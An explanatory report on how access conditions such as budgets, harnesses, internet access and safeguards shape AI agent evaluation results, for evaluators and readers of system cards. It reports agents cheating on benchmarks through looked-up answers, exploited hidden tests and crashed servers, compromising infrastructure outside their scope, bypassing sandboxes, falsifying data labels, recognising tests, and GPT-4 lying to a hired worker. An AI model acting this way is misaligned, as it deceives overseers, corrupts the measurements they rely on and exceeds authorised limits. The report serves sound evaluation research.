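UK AISI's curves count how many attempts had succeeded by each number of tokens. This is a good estimate of what would happen if someone stopped the runs at that point, but an agent that knew from the start that its budget was small may behave differently.

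*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a small experiment that separates the stated budget from the enforced one. With 115,000 output tokens, the model Flash-Next passed only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because the agent used up its budget before writing anything. In a control batch, the task text still gave the limit as 115,000, but the software allowed 230,000. Passes on the two tasks tested rose from 1 of 8 to 4 of 4. Adding a running count of used and remaining tokens to every tool result made no significant difference (12 of 16 runs passed, compared with 14 of 24), though the samples are too small to exclude a moderate effect. The results suggest that an evaluator who records only the limit in the task text may record the wrong budget.

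A maximum budget can also exceed what an agent uses, since some agents stop early. If the threat actor is a criminal with limited money, the cost per success may be more useful than either number. Irregular calculates it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, so ten $10 attempts with two successes would give $50. The figure is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit and never more than $60, which many criminals could afford.

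### One budget for 68 open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same budget for 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. The agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of model use and 72 hours of working time. It had no network access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

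Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, a score of 3%, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI used larger budgets and varied the agent's setup. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

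| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, which suggests that the larger budget mattered. But the model also had three or four attempts at each of them, and its setup varied, so comparing two successes with five is not a controlled experiment on budgets. Epoch AI does not treat the five successes as a benchmark score.

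The extra attempts also help in comparing models. If GPT-6 Astra resolves two conjectures and another model resolves none, that alone is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better. If two equally able models resolved two conjectures between them, one of them would resolve both about half the time. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on conjectures 74 and 126, which makes luck a poor explanation.

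Adamczewski and Bloom also disclose a mistake in the enforced budget. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software applied those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had really spent between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed conjecture 1 from the score, because its solution had cost $405. Without the correction, the score would have been three conjectures, or 4%.

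When the agent had spent $300 at the real prices, its budget tool displayed about $160 spent and $140 remaining. This information could not be corrected, and the agent might have worked differently with the true figures. An access record for this run therefore needs to include the intended limit, the enforced limit and the balance shown to the agent.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The 3% score still describes one attempt at $300, but an agent with internet access could now find some of the answers.

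### Looking up the answers

CAISI's review of its old transcripts gives the clearest published examples of agents finding answers online. Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring system.

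Contamination changes what a score measures. Suppose an agent would solve a fraction s of tasks unaided and finds answers online to a fraction f of the rest. Its success rate is s + (1 − s)f, so with s = 40% and f = 10% it scores 46%. A second agent that solves 44% unaided and never searches would rank lower, even though it is better at the skill the evaluator wanted to measure.

CAISI's figures count transcripts in which an agent succeeded by cheating. They include no comparison runs with the internet off, so they do not directly measure the 6-point difference in this example. CAISI treats the counts as lower bounds on successful cheating because its search may have missed cases. But an agent that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it, so the effect on the score could be smaller than the count.

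An average across models can also hide a large effect on one of them. On the 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI found three solutions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had obtained online, one by OpenAI's o3 and none by the other models. GPT-5's three solutions would account for 7.5 percentage points of its score if it had attempted each task once, but only 0.75 points if it had attempted each task ten times. CAISI ran different numbers of attempts for different models, so readers need those numbers to interpret the count.

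Scale AI, another evaluator, made a more direct comparison, which CAISI cites. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the benchmarks its agents were solving, their performance fell by about 15%. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a transcript count because Scale AI changed the access itself. However, the block also removed legitimate material, so someone would have to read the transcripts from both conditions to find out how much of the 15% came from copied answers.

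Internet access can distort some models' scores more than others. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, in UK AISI's study of cheating in its cyber tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models mostly bypassed sandbox restrictions. UK AISI concluded that this behaviour depends substantially on training methods, not only on raw capability. If an evaluator gave both groups internet access, the models more inclined to search would probably gain more.

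Removing internet access does not prevent agents from gaming the grader. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents succeeded in at least 4.8% of logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. This share is far higher than the shares for looked-up answers on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. An entry of "Internet: none" therefore rules out answers looked up online, but the evaluator still has to check for other sources of false successes.

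UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations. CAISI recommends AI-based analysis tools for large collections of transcripts, because spot checks may miss rare events. If 0.1% of transcripts contain a copied answer, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one.

### Two harnesses for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model with different harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%.

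The Standard harness is a minimal interface that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses for every provider's models. The model decides what to write in its visible notes, which carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. For example, a model that works out that a button rotates a wall has to write this down under the Standard harness or risk having to discover it again, while under the Provider Adapter its earlier reasoning is still available.

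| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

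The headline figures are the best score under each harness, and they also differ in reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. With effort held equal, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Higher spending does not explain the gain, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and effort that both harnesses solved, Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

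ARC Prize changed two features together, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction. Under the Standard harness, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort, so a single score at one setting may be unreliable. But the Provider Adapter's advantage is large at all six settings, which makes chance an implausible explanation.

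OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's harness retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this result.

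ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness allows a comparison of models under one interface, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A comparison of two models has to use the same harness for both. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

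Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with that harness, compared with the model's existing score of 30.16%. This is weaker evidence because the company has an interest in the result, and a reader would need to know whether both scores came from the same games, under the same budget and scoring rules.

More elaborate scaffolding doesn't always improve accuracy. The agent for the Erdős conjectures can delegate work to copies of itself, store notes between steps and keep a task list. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither this scaffold nor the offline collection of papers improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools on OEIS Open, a related benchmark of unsolved conjectures about integer sequences. They kept both in case future models make better use of them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an extra affordance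 raises a score, and have to test it with the model and tasks they are using.

### System prompts and safeguards

A harness can affect an agent's conduct as well as its ability. After agents in an internal cyber test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assigned scope. In this evaluation, agents attempt ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model).

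Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI says that the production harness and prompt of Codex, its coding product, reduced the figure to below 1% of the baseline in what it calls preliminary experiments. The baseline was a lighter, generic prompt of the kind OpenAI uses for research models. The two results agree in size, since 1% of the baseline is a 100-fold reduction, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether it tested both products or described one test in two ways.

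The reduction is hard to interpret without the baseline rate and the number of runs. A fall from 50% to 0.5% would still leave one compromise in every 200 runs, while a fall from 1% to 0.01% would leave one in 10,000. OpenAI would have needed tens of thousands of runs to measure that lower rate well. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so the result doesn't show that copying the prompt into a different scaffold would give the same protection.

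Even so, a difference this large means that the rate of misconduct in a bare research scaffold may be a very poor estimate of the rate in a product. A low rate in the product also does not show that a capability test of the same model, without the product's protections, is safe to run with open network routes.

Tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits show how much the configuration matters. In UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, described earlier, the model completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports the opposite order in its own evaluation, which gives models a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the sentence comparing the two, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's result was "without production safeguards" but does not say whether GPT-6 Astra's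 was too.

The results need not contradict each other, because the tests measured different things. OpenAI counted how often a model went beyond its target. UK AISI's figure is the share of runs with a completed attack, which equals the share of runs in which the agent tries multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. A more capable model can therefore have a higher figure even if it tries less often. For example, a model that tries in 40% of runs and succeeds in three quarters of those attempts completes an attack in 30% of runs, while a model that tries in 60% and succeeds in one tenth completes an attack in 6%. UK AISI's figures also come from runs with the classifiers off and with automated replies to requests for permission.

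Finding out which of these differences matters would take a controlled experiment. An evaluator could run both models in UK AISI's environment, count attempts separately from completed attacks, and change only the automated reply from "use your best judgement" to a refusal. The evaluator could then restore the classifiers in a further set of runs. Until then, neither pair of percentages supports a general claim that one model is more inclined than the other to exceed its scope.

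OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in simulation. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than a cyber test is. However, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) limits what its alignment results show about other settings.

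### Information the evaluator did not mean to give

An agent may recognise a test from details that no access record lists. In the OpenClaw experiment, for example, a sandboxed agent identified UK AISI and its operator. UK AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the result shows what a determined agent could discover, but not how often agents look for such information unprompted.

UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* identifies the kinds of information that gave it away. Evaluators can use them as a list of what to remove or replace before a test:

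- the organisation's domain names, including those in network settings and security certificates
- staff usernames
- hardware identifiers and version strings that reveal the cloud provider
- configuration files that describe internal services
- lists of other models that the organisation has used or trained

A list of available models is easy to overlook because it seems unrelated to the agent's task. In UK AISI's test, the agent reconstructed an accurate history of the institute's research themes from a list of over a thousand model names alone. A service that offers the agent one model should therefore not list the others.

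Removing these details once may not be enough. UK AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round of prompts, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Before a propensity test, an evaluator could have a separate agent search a copy of the environment for identifying details, correct what it finds and repeat the search. The evaluator can then note in the access record what the search covered and what it still found at the end.

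The agent in UK AISI's experiment also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about the institute's work. A model that reaches this conclusion could behave better than usual or deliberately underperform, and either would make its score a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Removing every identifying detail may not solve the problem, because an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test. An evaluator who deletes a real employee's username from a simulated workstation should replace it with a fictional employee's name, files and work history.

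## What system cards and third-party reports say, and how gaps mislead readers

Readers can account for the effects of tools, budgets and safeguards only if the report states what they were. Current reports vary in how much of this they disclose. For example, in its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI gave the token budget for every result but did not list the tools the model could use.

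### Reviews of disclosure

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. For each one, it covers six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. Its researchers chose depth over breadth because the most widely deployed agents are likely to have the greatest effects. The sample therefore can't show how well smaller developers document their agents. The Index also describes products, while questions about access concern individual tests. A developer could publish a lot about how it evaluates an agent and still leave out the network settings of every test.

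*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* addresses the question more directly, because it compares model reports with each of STREAM's criteria. But it covers only three reports, all from before the standard existed, so any omissions did not break a commitment to follow it. Developers may also have shared some of the missing details privately with outside experts, since several already share many details of their evaluations with organisations such as national AI safety institutes. A gap in a public report means that the public cannot check something, but others may have checked it.

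Reviews of agents' logs can find conditions that no report mentions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 21,730 agent runs containing more than 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The researchers used Docent, which searches transcripts with the help of a language model, on the logs of four benchmarks: CORE-Bench, AssistantBench, SciCode and the airline section of TAU-bench. Many agents had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Some took actions that would be disastrous in a real product, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers also found a major bug in a TAU-bench scaffold through the logs, but only after paying for a large set of runs.

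A table of scores would show none of these problems. But a language model did part of the classification, so it may have missed some cases and mislabelled others. A reader who wants to know how common the shortcuts were needs the number of transcripts searched, the number flagged, and the share of flags that a person confirmed.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that logs also include the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. Suppose the correct answer is "3.5 hours" and an agent submits "210 minutes". A grader that compares the exact text will mark this wrong. A reader who sees only the final score would count the run as the agent's failure, but a reader who also sees the scoring rule could tell that the grader was at fault.

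### Two third-party reports, field by field

UK AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In June, METR (2026) reported mainly on the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to complete long software tasks. The table compares what the two posts state about the agent's access. The comparison is this report's own reading of the posts, and "not found" means only that the post does not give the information.

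| Field | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | ReAct agent harness; list of tools not found | Not found |
| Network | Not found | Network access for the attacks; its extent not found |
| Permissions and credentials | Not found | Not found |
| Processors and memory | Not found | Not found |
| Time limit | Not found | Not found |
| Token budget | Not found | 2.5 million or 50 million in capture-the-flag tasks; 100 million in cyber ranges |
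| Attempts | Not found | 5 in capture-the-flag tasks; 10 on The Last Ones |
| Safeguards | METR received the final version and a "railfree" one; which of them produced the scores not found | Not found |
| Human help during runs | Not found | Not found |
| Scoring | Three treatments of cheating, with an estimate for each | Success rates; steps completed out of 32; complete solutions |

Many of the gaps probably have an innocent explanation, since both posts are summaries. METR refers to its standard methodology and an existing set of tasks, and UK AISI refers to a separate paper for details of its range. These references fill the gaps only if the evaluator says that the same settings applied this time. Otherwise, a reader who finds a time limit in an older paper has to guess whether it still applied.

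UK AISI's entry on network access is harder to interpret. The institute says it explicitly directed the model to carry out attacks and gave it network access to do so. This could mean access to the simulated company's network, the internet, or both. A phrase such as "the simulated network only" would have made this clear.

The safeguards entry for METR's report has a similar ambiguity. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and another version that METR calls "railfree", which presumably had fewer protections. The post does not specify which version the estimates are for. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness, but METR's comparison with earlier models refers to METR's own ReAct harness. A list of what the evaluator received therefore does not show what the agent had in each run.

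### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring row of METR's report is much better than its other entries. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates the model's time horizon at 50% reliability from its results on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

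METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and did not consider any of the results a robust measurement.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

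The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model honestly completes every task of up to four hours and cheats on every task of eight hours or more. If cheating counts as failure, the 50% point lies between four and eight hours. If it counts as success, the model never fails, so the evaluator has to extrapolate beyond the longest task. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, no evidence remains about tasks longer than four hours. METR had this last problem with several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

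A report with only one of these figures would have misled readers about the model's rank. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both. METR considers the higher figure well outside the range its tasks can reliably measure.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. This is a reasonable way to judge when the main measurement fails. But the conclusion is not a result of the time-horizon test, and readers cannot fully check it without the scores OpenAI supplied.

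The post leaves out conditions that may affect the cheating rate. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. To determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than a later model, another evaluator would need those prompts, or at least the passages about which strategies were forbidden.

METR also disclosed the terms of its work with OpenAI. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says their review changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

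### What the system cards state

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 are much broader than the two third-party posts. Each card combines many tests by several teams, so no single description of the agent's access could be accurate for all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives different conditions for different tests.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Conditions stated in the card |
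|---|---|
| Attempts to bypass refusals (jailbreaks) | The main model, without the safeguards used in production |
| Gray Swan's hidden-instruction attacks | A version with safeguards enabled; success rates for up to 15 attempts per scenario |
| Hard ExploitGym tasks with planted targets | No cyber safeguards; headline comparison at maximum reasoning effort |
| Replayed internal coding tasks | Production Codex harness and system prompt; a language model simulates the tools' responses |
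| UK AISI's supply-chain simulation | No real network or outside system within reach; language models simulate all tool calls |
| Apollo Research's deception tests | A near-final version; three days of testing, two of them with the model's written reasoning visible |

These entries answer some questions that shorter accounts leave open. In the ExploitGym test, the agent must find a secret, and OpenAI planted a second copy of it in an off-limits part of the test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. According to the card, the whole group of tests ran without system-level safeguards, so readers can rule them out as the reason GPT-6 Astra did better.

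OpenAI notes that the zero comes from a test that covers only two planted services during unusually difficult tasks, and that it does not establish that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary. Other tests in the card support this caution. When denied access to something in a simulated workplace, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The card reports run counts for UK AISI's supply-chain simulation and shows the effect of the instructions. The agent worked on a difficult cyber task on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the prompt did not mention the internet. It did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when UK AISI more explicitly ruled out internet access. Readers who saw only the first rate would form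 a very different impression of the model from readers who saw only the second.

Even this level of detail doesn't explain why the 29.2% that UK AISI later published for completed supply-chain attacks is more than twice the 12% in the card. The two figures may come from different prompts, model versions or scoring rules, so neither can safely be quoted as "the" rate for the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also identifies the configuration behind several results. It reports that the company tested the model as an agent in its Claude Code product and in computer-use settings without the additional safeguards it applies in production. For a test of simulated influence campaigns, the company used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training.

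A system card's summary can make outside evidence seem broader than it is. In the Claude Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concludes that the model is far from replacing its research staff and says that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), in the same card, describes its own contribution as preliminary. METR tested the model on five tasks over ten business days and did not try to verify whether it complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's draft, although METR approved the final text. The phrase "consistent with" is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that external testers had independently verified Anthropic's conclusion.

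Google's practice is harder to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, briefly described many tests without giving the results. He makes the same complaint, less often, about Anthropic's 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5. This is one reader's opinion of two older documents, but the gap he describes is a distinct one, and a test's conditions without its result are no more useful to an outside reader than a score without its conditions.

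### Corrections after publication

Both companies publish dated change logs, and some entries concern test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first described one test as having a limit of 1 million tokens. Six days later, Anthropic changed the description to an unlimited token budget. The score may have been correct all along, but comparing it with another model's score at 1 million tokens would have been unfair.

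OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, nearly three weeks after publishing the model's system card because the original tests were misconfigured. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways, according to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

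Such entries are a good sign, because configuration mistakes are common and a document without corrections may contain undiscovered ones. They are most useful when they give the old value, the new value and the reason for the change. Readers could not tell from an entry such as "updated scores" whether the model, the access or the arithmetic had changed.

### "The model cannot do it"

If a report doesn't say what access the agent had, readers may mistake a failure under narrow conditions for a limit of the model. UK AISI guarded against this misreading in its account of Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the simulation, but UK AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

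The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model had changed, this result is not evidence about the effect of access. Reports should still name the exact version that failed, since the claim "Claude Mythos cannot complete Cooling Tower" was soon out of date.

Token budgets create the same risk. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, UK AISI gave newer models up to 100 million tokens but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million. Every successful model has needed at least 30 million, so the older models could not have finished within their budget unless they were more efficient than their successors. The Decoder's account of the results is better evidence that the older models were weaker, because GPT-4o's progress levelled off early and extra tokens would probably have helped it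 little.

An agent may not mention that a tool is missing, which can make the problem harder to notice. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to acknowledge the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. An evaluator who relied on final messages to discover broken tools would therefore miss more of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and could mistake some of these faults for a lack of ability.

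A failure can also support a safety claim that holds only while the model's access stays the same. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, posed low risk from automated AI research and from copying itself. Its reasons included an estimated time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and the absence of any risk-critical change to the model's affordances. If a company later gave the model broad access to its computing systems, the time horizon would stay the same, but the second reason would no longer apply. Readers of a report that mentioned only the time horizon would have no reason to reconsider the low-risk judgment.

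### "The model did it alone"

Reports that omit human help can make an agent seem more independent than it was. The best-known case is the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI published in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had examined whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one example from the card, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. It asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

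Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 had gone online, found a worker and hired one by itself. The evaluators later explained that people had played a much larger part. GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher carried out its actions on the website and also gave it prompts and hints. The anecdote spread more widely than the system card's conclusion that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help.

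Given the correction, the example is poor evidence that GPT-4 could plan and complete the hiring of a worker, because people did some of that work. It is still evidence that the model would write a false statement to a stranger when this helped with its task. Two sentences in an access record, stating who operated the browser and which messages the model wrote, could have helped readers distinguish these claims.

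Human help can also come after a run. In Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), a software developer describes leaving Claude Opus 5.5 to work on six code repositories overnight. The model worked unattended for more than 18 hours, and the result needed "minimal reworking". This is a customer's testimonial, not a controlled test, and "unattended" describes only the run itself. A person chose the task beforehand and corrected the work afterwards. Readers cannot estimate how much labour the agent saved without knowing how many hours that person spent.

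UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview could attack vulnerable networks autonomously. Nothing in its post suggests that people helped during the runs, and the institute says it directed the model to attack. "Autonomously" therefore describes how the model carried out its instructions, and is not evidence that it would begin such an attack unprompted. The claim would be easier to rely on if the post stated that no person answered questions or repaired machines during the runs.

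### "The public product would do this"

In Anthropic's tests without production safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests as an agent less often than any other model in the comparison. Help Net Security reports that the released product sends most cybersecurity tasks to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has also added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they take effect. The refusal rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by itself therefore does not predict what a customer would receive, but a reader unaware of these measures might conclude that customers can now get help with cyberattacks that earlier products would have refused. The rate is still useful to Anthropic's safety staff and to anyone worried about the theft of the model.

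Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable 5.1, while direct access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic bases its assessment of dangerous capabilities on Mythos 5.1. A headline that attributed Mythos 5.1's cyber scores to "Anthropic's new model" would be correct about the model but would mislead readers about the public product, which has different safeguards.

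The size of the error can vary greatly between models. OpenAI tested four models on deliberately confusing workplace tasks, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tasks with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which sets out when an agent must ask the user for approval. The percentages are the share of runs with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

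| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without the policy is more than double its rate in the default configuration, so quoting the first as if it were the second would mislead readers. For GPT-6 Astra, the same mistake would hardly matter. The policy also changes which model does worst, from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol, although the gap is small in both columns. These figures don't show how often ordinary users will have such problems, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause them.

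The card reports 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour in 54,218 replayed Codex tasks (0.063%) for GPT-6 Astra, and 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to real use, but OpenAI recommends the figures mainly as evidence about its internal use, and staff at an AI company may use an agent very differently from customers.

### "Model A beats model B"

A ranking is fair only if the models had comparable access and enough attempts. UK AISI's results on The Last Ones include attempt counts, which help readers judge the evidence. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in none of its 10 attempts at the same budget. If the two models were equally good, Claude Mythos Preview would get all three successes about one time in ten, so these completions alone are weak evidence of a difference. GPT-5.3-Codex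 had only five attempts at the full budget, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five about 17% of the time.

UK AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 out of 32 for Claude Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average uses information from every attempt, and this gap makes a real difference between the models more plausible. UK AISI plots progress against tokens used, so readers can correct for unequal token budgets without repeating the experiment. They can compare all the models at 10 million tokens instead of one at 100 million and another at 10 million. The graph also shows the range between the best and worst runs.

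Two models can sometimes be compared even when one was run far more often than the other. In one of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 46%, but even the lower end is more than 100 times GPT-6 Astra's rate. A more serious problem is that GPT-6 Astra often recognised that it was being tested. At maximum reasoning effort, it mentioned this in its written reasoning in 50.6% of samples. Apollo Research therefore did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

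The older model in a comparison may also have changed since its release. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions. It adds that most scores from previous system cards are not directly comparable with the new ones because graders, datasets and policies have changed. If a reader compares GPT-5.6 Sol's score in its own card with GPT-6 Astra's in the new one, the difference may partly reflect a new grader.

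Public leaderboards have this problem on a larger scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because agent tests are expensive. Because some models ran with several scaffolds, researchers can use statistics to separate some of the effects of the model from those of the scaffold.

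Suppose model A scores 60% with one scaffold and model B scores 50% with another. A third model scored 40% with A's scaffold and 30% with B's, which suggests that A's scaffold is worth ten points and would account for the whole gap between A and B. This calculation assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Anthropic's experiment with memory limits gives reason to doubt that, because a change of resources could reverse the order of two models on one task. When an important decision depends on the comparison, the evaluator should run A and B with the same scaffold.

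## Three 2026 incidents in which test agents reached real systems

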